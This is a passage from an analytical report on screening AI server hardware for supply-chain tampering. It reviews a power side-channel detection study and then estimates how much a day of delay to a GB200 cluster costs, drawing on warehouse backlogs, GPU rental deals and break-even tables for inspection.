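Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tried this on a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, of the kind that might manage a drone's sensors and motors. They recorded its power use 2,000 times while it encrypted data with its normal firmware, trained a model on 1,600 of those recordings, and used the other 400 to set the alarm threshold. The training data included no examples of tampering, which matters because a defender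 can't know in advance what an attacker will do.

The researchers then loaded firmware with four malicious changes and made another 2,000 recordings. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal recordings, the model flagged 93.2% of the tampered ones. At 5% false alarms, it flagged 97.1%.

They also tested each change separately, with 1,000 recordings apiece:

| Malicious change | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
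|---|---|---|
| Extra computation triggered by a particular input | 100% | 100% |
| Added delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in the encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% | 0% |

The model missed the hidden command completely because nobody used it during the recording. Thummala and colleagues included the command to show this limit. A spy would probably prefer this kind of change, which does nothing until someone sends the right signal.

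Some of the results suggest that the model was reacting to more than the malicious code. The researchers describe the hidden-command result as no better than chance, but random guessing would have flagged about 5% of the recordings at the looser threshold, and the model flagged none. The hidden command also scored zero on the paper's overall measure of detection, where chance scores 0.5, which means the model rated every recording with the hidden command as more normal than the genuine ones. Something else must have differed between the two sets, such as the arrangement of the code or a slow drift in the measuring equipment. The 100% result is also surprising, because random inputs would trigger the extra computation only once in 256 recordings. It would make sense if the researchers chose inputs that triggered it every time.

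All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the 93.2% is a share of recordings and doesn't show how many tampered chips the method would catch. Genuine chips differ from each other, and a model trained on one chip may raise false alarms on the next. Thummala and colleagues say the method needs testing on more devices and in more sessions. They also changed only the firmware, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the method would detect an extra chip on a board.

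The method's speed is promising, since making 2,000 recordings took minutes and checking a new one takes very little computing. The researchers see it as a middle step between a basic function test, which is quick but easy to fool, and X-rays or taking a chip apart, which they say take hours to days per part. They suggest using it at the end of manufacturing, on arrival at the buyer, and during repairs. In an AI server, a technician could take the measurements during the factory's tests of the management controller or during the stress test on site, adding almost nothing to the schedule.

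Measuring the power of the whole tray would not reveal a small implant. A 50-milliwatt implant would add less than a thousandth of one percent to the power of a seven-kilowatt tray. The technician would have to measure the supply to one chip, which may require a connection that the board doesn't have. The management controller is the obvious chip to measure because it is small and valuable to an attacker. The reference cluster has about 88,000 of these controllers, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per controller would send about 880 for closer inspection. The buyer would also need a new model for each type of controller, and possibly after each firmware update.

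For now, electrical screening is worth trying as an extra check because it takes so little time, but it shouldn't replace the pictures.

### Do servers have to wait for power anyway?

If power and buildings are the bottleneck, a buyer could inspect every server while it waits, without delaying the cluster. The best evidence for this comes from Amazon. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) cites internal emails, seen by Business Insider, showing that the company expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and another $3 billion each month after that. Some of its data centres had room for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, so Amazon put racks in intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting them into data centres.

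Data Gravity gives a price of just under $5 million per GB300 rack, so $3 billion a month buys about 600 racks, or 20 a day. That is slightly more than the reference cluster receives, so a crew that could keep up with the reference cluster could take apart most of the racks arriving under this programme. Inspection would not delay the racks that are waiting for power.

Amazon also now takes ownership of finished racks before they reach a data centre, rather than on arrival as it used to, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). This would make a warehouse inspection simpler because the buyer already owns the racks, though the buyer would still need the manufacturer's agreement to protect the warranty. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks in a warehouse "best business practice". 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese-language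 account of the same documents, adds that Amazon is building housing in West Texas because plumbers and electricians are scarce there.

PC Gamer's *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs* also describes Microsoft as having more AI GPUs than it could power. But neither this case nor Amazon's shows what share of a company's racks has to wait, or for how long. A company with some racks in storage may install others the day they arrive.

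Industry-wide figures are more disputed. The consultancy occamedge, in *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, says 26% of data-centre projects due in 2025 fell behind schedule, and repeats a projection that close to half of those planned in the US for 2026 will be late or cancelled. Its own study of 18 power projects, which included data centres, gas plants and mines, found average delays of about two months for the most standardized third and ten months for the least standardized. Final testing and handover took 1.1 months for standardized projects and 5.4 months for the others. The sample is small, and occamedge sells services for tracking this kind of risk.

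Knuhtsen and colleagues strongly dispute the claim about half of the projects. They trace it to a Bloomberg article that used data from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2026 and found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis counted more than that under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. Most of the supposedly late projects were early announcements that often had no permits, financing or equipment on order, and experienced forecasters had never expected them to open in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its end-of-2026 forecast by only about 1% for data centres the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

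SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to call its rivals' work careless, but its main argument is convincing. A project that exists only as a press release has no servers to inspect, so inspection matters only for projects far enough along to order racks. If most of those are on time, there may be very little spare time to inspect the racks.

Some advanced projects do run late. Nebius's data centre in New Jersey was due to have 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that it had roughly 25 in mid-December, because suppliers delivered equipment late and installing the cooling took much longer than putting up the building. Any racks that arrived on the original schedule would have had months to spare for inspection.

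A very long delay is less useful to an inspector. SemiAnalysis expects Oracle's campus in New Mexico to get power in 2029 instead of 2027 because of gas pipeline problems. Oracle is unlikely to leave racks in a warehouse for two years when it could send them to another site. The best opportunity for inspection is a delay of a few weeks or months that the buyer learns about after the racks have shipped.

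### When the racks are late

In early 2025, buyers of NVIDIA's GB200 were waiting for deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, reports that suppliers spent several months dealing with overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Shipments began at the end of the first quarter. A buyer whose building was finished by then had no spare time in the schedule, so a slow inspection would have delayed the cluster further.

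The hardware can delay the building as well. Core Scientific, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, blamed part of a delay there on having to redesign its infrastructure for the GB200. Permits, weather and construction problems also contributed, and occamedge puts the delay at 60 days. In such a case, a buyer might receive its racks late and still find the building unready, so the slack is hard to predict.

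Companies are also finding ways around the power shortage. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers generating electricity on site, ordering transformers well before construction starts, and using prefabricated sections to save labour. According to occamedge, xAI got 300 megawatts running in Memphis in four months by skipping environmental permits, and now faces a lawsuit. Racks spend less time waiting for power as companies get better at finding it.

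The first racks of a new generation are probably the hardest to inspect without causing a delay. Wccftech reports that manufacturers expected to make 12,000 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in 2026, shared among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. When racks are that scarce, a buyer will want to switch them on immediately. Inspectors will also have had the least practice with them and the fewest trusted units for comparison. Taking photographs and X-rays on the production line is most valuable for these racks because it adds only minutes.

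Later in a generation, a buyer could adjust the inspection to each rack's slack. A rack going to a hall that already has power would get an hour per tray with the lid off, while one that has to wait for power would get the full inspection. An attacker who knew this rule would target racks going to powered halls, so the buyer should also fully inspect some of those at random and accept that they'll be a day late.

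## What does a day of delay cost?

Starting the whole reference cluster a day late costs between $3 million and $51 million, depending on what the cluster would otherwise have earned. Recent rental contracts are the best evidence of what companies will pay to use GPUs now, and they suggest $13 million to $28 million. At those prices, taking apart every compute tray and X-raying its main boards costs as much as a delay of one to three days.

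### Idle hardware

Servers lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Spreading the $5.5 billion hardware cost evenly over five years gives a loss of $3.0 million a day. The figure rises to $5.0 million if the servers stay useful for three years and falls to $2.2 million if they last seven.

Spreading the loss of value evenly over time probably understates the cost of a late start. Servers lose value mainly because better ones come out, so the early months are worth the most. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter article by ambitioncapital about the rush to build data centres, says that rental margins on AI chips are highest in the first 12 to 24 months after release. If the cluster lost a third of its value in the first year, the loss would average $5 million a day.

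The building also costs money while the cluster is idle. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site full of GB200 racks costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including servers, building, financing, staff and electricity. For the reference cluster's 185 megawatts, that is $4.3 million a day. An idle cluster would save about $0.3 million of that in electricity, based on Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilization and 14% extra power for cooling and other equipment. That leaves $4 million as a reasonable estimate of the owner's daily cost for an idle cluster.

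### Average market revenue

A company buys a cluster to earn more than it costs, so lost revenue may be a better measure. occamedge estimates that a gigawatt of capacity for inference, which means running trained models for users, brings in $10 to $12 billion a year. At that rate, the reference cluster would earn $5.1 to $6.1 million a day. If the hardware is busy only 80% to 90% of the time, as occamedge assumes, the range falls to $4.1 to $5.5 million.

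The reference cluster's 185 megawatts cover only its racks. If occamedge's gigawatt also includes cooling, the comparable figure for the cluster is about 211 megawatts, which raises the estimated daily revenue by 14%.

These estimates look low for 2026 because some AI companies now pay more than this just to rent GPUs, and they would lose money if the GPUs earned them less than the rent. The range may still be a fair average across the industry, since many operators signed long contracts when prices were lower.

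### What Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX

The AI company Anthropic rents GPUs from SpaceX at the two Colossus sites. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to a clause in SpaceX's original filing for its stock-market listing, reproduced in Willison (2026). The revised filing, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, adds that this price covers about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs. That is $41 million a day for all of them, or just under $13 million a day for 100,800 GPUs.

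The two companies have since agreed a much larger deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites Anthropic's October 2026 listing documents, which put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects that in December. A GPU count for the larger deal is hard to find, and the increase could reflect more GPUs, newer ones or a higher price for each, so the June terms are still the better basis for a price per GPU.

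Many of the GPUs in the June deal are older than those in the reference cluster. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists H100 and H200 chips, which came before the GB200, among those at Colossus 1. If Anthropic rents all of that site, as robonomics assumes, about 200,000 of the 325,000 GPUs it rents are older chips. A cluster of only GB200s should therefore earn more than $13 million a day.

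Google's contract is a closer match. SpaceX disclosed it on 5 June 2026 in a supplement to its listing documents (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, 2026). It covers about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month (Fortune, 2026). The GPUs are probably mostly GB200s and GB300s, since those are the main types in Colossus 2, according to robonomics. That is about $11.50 per GPU per hour, or $28 million a day for the reference cluster. At CoreWeave's list price of $10.50 per GPU per hour, the cluster would cost $25 million a day.

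Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic, and the age of the chips probably explains only part of the difference. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for its 125,000 newer GPUs, it would be paying only about $205 million a month for the 200,000 older ones, or $1.40 an hour each, which seems too low. Anthropic probably got a better price for the newer chips as well, perhaps because it signed first and rented more.

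Pricing the Anthropic deal by power gives a similar result to pricing it by GPU. robonomics estimates that the 325,000 GPUs need about 590 megawatts. That makes the price about $25 billion per gigawatt-year, or $13 million a day for the reference cluster. If the 590 megawatts include cooling, the servers alone draw about 520 megawatts, and the daily figure rises to nearly $15 million.

Definitions of a gigawatt can differ by much more than the power used for cooling. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the two Colossus sites together at about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power", with more available for running the data centres. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 alone is about a quarter higher than that combined total. The two figures may also be for different dates, but a price per gigawatt isn't much use without knowing what the gigawatt covers.

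### Revenue from selling a model

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), which estimates that a gigawatt used for inference can bring in $100 billion a year in API revenue, which is what customers pay to use a model from their own software. It puts the gross margin at over 90%. For the reference cluster, that is $51 million a day in revenue and about $46 million in gross profit.

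This is a best case that assumes the company has a leading model, customers who will buy everything the cluster can produce at current prices, and no other use for the GPUs. In practice, AI companies also use GPUs for research, training and free users. A company short of capacity will presumably serve its best-paying customers first, so its next cluster should earn less per GPU than its existing ones.

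SemiAnalysis sells economic models of the AI industry, and the public part of its article does not show the full calculation. The estimate is still useful as an upper limit for a company that is turning away paying customers.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table converts each measure to a daily cost for the reference cluster.

| Measure | Basis | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the building | $150 million per gigawatt-month (occamedge) | $0.9 million |
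| Loss of hardware value | $5.5 billion over five years | $3.0 million |
| Cost of owning and running the cluster | $8.5 million per megawatt-year (Epoch AI) | $4.3 million |
| Average market revenue | $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt-year (occamedge) | $5 to $6 million |
| Anthropic's rent, June terms | $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs | $13 million |
| Google's rent | $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs | $28 million |
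| API revenue, best case | $100 billion per gigawatt-year (Holbrook and colleagues) | $51 million |

Much of the difference depends on who bears the loss. One company may lease out the building, a second may fill it with servers and rent out the GPUs, and a third may use the GPUs to sell a model. Each company's revenue has to cover what it pays the one before it, so adding the rows would count the same money several times. For example, an owner who loses $13 million in rent doesn't lose another $3 million in hardware value, because the rent was supposed to pay for the hardware.

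The cost of a delay also depends on whether the cluster can run for longer to make up for it. Suppose a cluster would earn $13 million on its first day and $4 million on a day at the end of its life. If the owner can keep it running for one extra day at the end, a day's delay costs $9 million. If the cluster has to close on a fixed date, perhaps because newer servers need the power, the delay costs the full $13 million.

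ambitioncapital's figures illustrate the difference. A 100-megawatt site with Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200) can earn nearly $200 million a month, which is $12 million a day for the reference cluster. But ambitioncapital estimates that a whole year's delay would reduce the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt site by only $550 million, or 5.5%. That works out at $2.8 million a day for the reference cluster, less than a quarter of the lost revenue. The newsletter doesn't show how it calculated the loss, but the gap makes sense if a late site still earns most of its revenue eventually.

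The rental prices are the best guide to the cost of a short delay to a cluster that already has customers. They come from large contracts that companies signed in 2026 and apply to the period when a new cluster would start work.

### What companies have paid to save time

QTS, a data-centre developer, paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months, according to ambitioncapital, which attributes the figure to a filing with the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. That is about $458,000 a day, so each day was worth at least that much to QTS on average.

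The figure is second-hand, and ambitioncapital does not give the project's size, so we can't reliably scale the figure to the reference cluster. It is plausible for a developer because, at occamedge's estimate of $150 million per gigawatt-month, $458,000 a day is the rent for a site of about 93 megawatts. A developer like QTS earns rent for a building with power, so it has less reason to pay for speed than a company with customers waiting for the GPUs.

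Developers also pay for speed by building their own power plants instead of waiting for the grid. ambitioncapital cites an estimate from the developer Crusoe that on-site power adds $8 to $10 billion per gigawatt to the cost of a data centre and now saves about 480 days. For the reference cluster, that is $3.1 to $3.9 million for each day saved. Holbrook and colleagues put a power plant for a one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion, which lowers the reference cluster's figure to $1.9 million a day. Some of this money buys electricity that the developer would otherwise get from the grid, so the price of speed alone is lower.

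Buyers apparently think the speed is worth the higher price. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI. They argue that paying twice as much for faster power is an easy decision when a model developer can earn back the cost of the plant in 20 days.

Google is paying for time even more directly. In The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*, a Google Cloud spokesperson describes the contract as a short-term way to get "bridge capacity". At Google's rate, the reference cluster would cost $28 million a day to rent and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about $4.3 million a day to own and run. Part of the $23 million difference is SpaceX's normal profit and payment for its risk, but much of it is probably the price of having the GPUs now. Anthropic also pays extra for short-term capacity, on which it spent $5.0 billion in one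 quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

Share prices are a much less reliable measure. CoreWeave lost $33 billion in market value in the months after the 60-day delay at its 260-megawatt Denton site, and occamedge treats the delay as one of the causes. Dividing the loss by the delay gives $550 million a day, more than ten times the highest estimate in the table. Investors were probably reacting to much more than 60 days of missing revenue at one site, including CoreWeave's lower spending plans.

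### A late rack costs much less than a late cluster

Most large sites are switched on in stages, so a delay to some racks doesn't have to stop the rest. Each day of delay costs about $2,100 per rack in lost hardware value, $9,100 at Anthropic's June price, $20,000 at Google's, or $36,000 in best-case API revenue, based on dividing the cluster's daily cost by its 1,400 racks. If inspectors hold 100 racks for ten days, the owner loses about $9 million at Anthropic's price. Delaying the whole cluster for ten days would cost $127 million at the same price.

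If the schedule has no slack and a steady inspection line holds each rack for one day, the owner still loses a full cluster-day, because all 1,400 racks start a day late. The total loss is the same whether the delays are staggered or simultaneous.

A crew that is too small costs far more. With 240 technicians instead of 360, the delay costs about $290 million at Anthropic's price if the owner can use each rack as soon as it is ready. If the owner has to wait for the last rack, which is ready 46 days late, the delay costs nearly $590 million. The smaller crew doesn't save on wages, because it works the same total hours over a longer period.

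Holding suspicious trays for analysis can also be expensive if it keeps whole racks out of use. If analysts hold one tray in a hundred for a week, the delay costs about $0.9 million at Anthropic's price when racks can run without the missing trays, but nearly $15 million when they can't, because about 230 racks stand idle. Keeping 252 spare trays for 90 days costs about $3 million, so spares are worth having unless the racks can run with trays missing.

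Contracts can make a long delay suddenly more expensive. Virginia Business reports that SpaceX had to give Google access to all the agreed GPUs by 30 September 2026, with a one-month grace period. After that, Google could either pay proportionately less for the GPUs it had or end the agreement at once. If only a few racks were late, Google would probably have paid less. But if SpaceX had missed the deadline badly, it could have lost the whole contract, including about $5.5 billion in fees for the six months before Google could otherwise leave. An owner with a contract like this should keep some of the grace period in reserve, because other work may run late too.

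### Being first with a new model

None of these prices includes the value of releasing a better model before a competitor does. If a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue expects a new model to raise that by 10%, a one-day delay would cost it about $14 million in revenue. It could lose more if customers switch to a competitor in the meantime and stay there.

A day's delay to the cluster delays the model by a day only if training needs the new cluster and no other step is holding up the release. A company can start training before every rack is ready, or do some of the work on older GPUs. At the first Colossus cluster, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to ambitioncapital. A company working that fast would notice an extra day, but training runs already lose time to ordinary faults. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions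 in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Meta kept effective training time above 90%, so it may have lost up to five days.

Google estimates that a 1% improvement in delivered training time on a job using 20,000 GPUs is worth more than $1 million, according to Occam Edge. If such a job lasts 90 days, a day of training on the reference cluster is worth at least $5.6 million. That is closer to the average market revenue than to the recent rental prices, and it presumably leaves out any advantage from being first.

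### When demand is weak

A company with GPUs to spare loses little if more arrive late. Fortune describes the capacity SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google as unused. In the first quarter of 2026, before those deals, SpaceX's AI business made an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million. If SpaceX had been waiting for another cluster it couldn't use, a day's delay would have cost it no sales and saved about $0.3 million in electricity.

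The servers would still have lost value, but inspection would not have caused that loss. In a weak market, even the $3 million a day for idle hardware overstates the cost of a delay.

SpaceX found customers within months, and told the US securities regulator that it could easily find others if Anthropic left. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX made this argument while explaining why it didn't have to publish the contract, so it had a reason to sound confident. Under the two Anthropic agreements, either party can give 90 days' notice from January and March 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have many GPUs to rent out at once, and prices could fall.

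Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, predicted that most of more than 200 smaller companies that rent out GPUs would fail or merge because lenders had largely stopped funding them, according to 杨's Chinese-language report *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Musk was also arguing that SpaceX is safer than its rivals. Failures caused by a shortage of loans, rather than a shortage of customers, wouldn't necessarily make GPUs cheaper to rent.

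A buyer should therefore use the price it expects when the cluster opens, rather than the price reported in the news when it orders the servers. The cost of delay is fairly clear for a cluster with a signed customer, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to $28 million a day for a cluster without one.

### How many days of delay equal the cost of inspection?

The break-even formula is:

break-even delay = total cost of the inspection programme ÷ cost of one day's delay

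The table applies it to the four inspection programmes. The totals include the estimated damage to trays, and each of the last two rows includes the work in the row above it. Each of the last five columns shows how many days of delay to the whole cluster would cost as much as the inspection.

| Programme | Total cost | Hardware value, $3.0 million a day | Market revenue, $5.6 million | Anthropic's rent, $12.7 million | Google's rent, $28 million | API revenue, $51 million |
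|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, lid off | $5 million | 1.7 days | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph, taken apart | $35 million | 12 days | 6 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Add fast X-ray | $37 million | 12 days | 7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Add wiring scan | $246 million | 82 days | 44 | 19 | 9 | 5 |

The inspection costs are as uncertain as the cost of a day of delay. The fast X-ray programme could cost from $11 million to $138 million, equal to 0.9 to 11 days of delay at Anthropic's price per day.

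If the build schedule has no slack, the one-day delay with a well-staffed crew adds about a third to the cost of the fast X-ray programme at Anthropic's price. Valued at the best-case API revenue, the delay costs more than the inspection. An inspection that only lifts the lid takes about an hour of labour, so it shouldn't keep a tray out for a whole day. If each tray is away for two hours, the delay costs about $1 million at Anthropic's price.

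The wiring scan keeps each tray away for about four and a half days, even with enough CT machines. That delay adds $57 million at Anthropic's price, much less than the $246 million for the programme.

Inspecting the trays after the 147-hour stress test would be one of the most expensive mistakes a buyer could make, because the test would have to be repeated. Delaying every rack by six days would cost $78 million in total at Anthropic's price, about twice as much as taking all the trays apart and X-raying their boards.

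Spending a lot to keep the inspection line moving is also worthwhile. A spare $500,000 X-ray machine pays for itself if it saves the whole cluster one hour of delay at the rent Anthropic pays, or four hours if delay is valued by the hardware's lost value. Doubling the technicians' pay for the full camera inspection would cost about $8.6 million, which is less than Anthropic pays in rent for a day.
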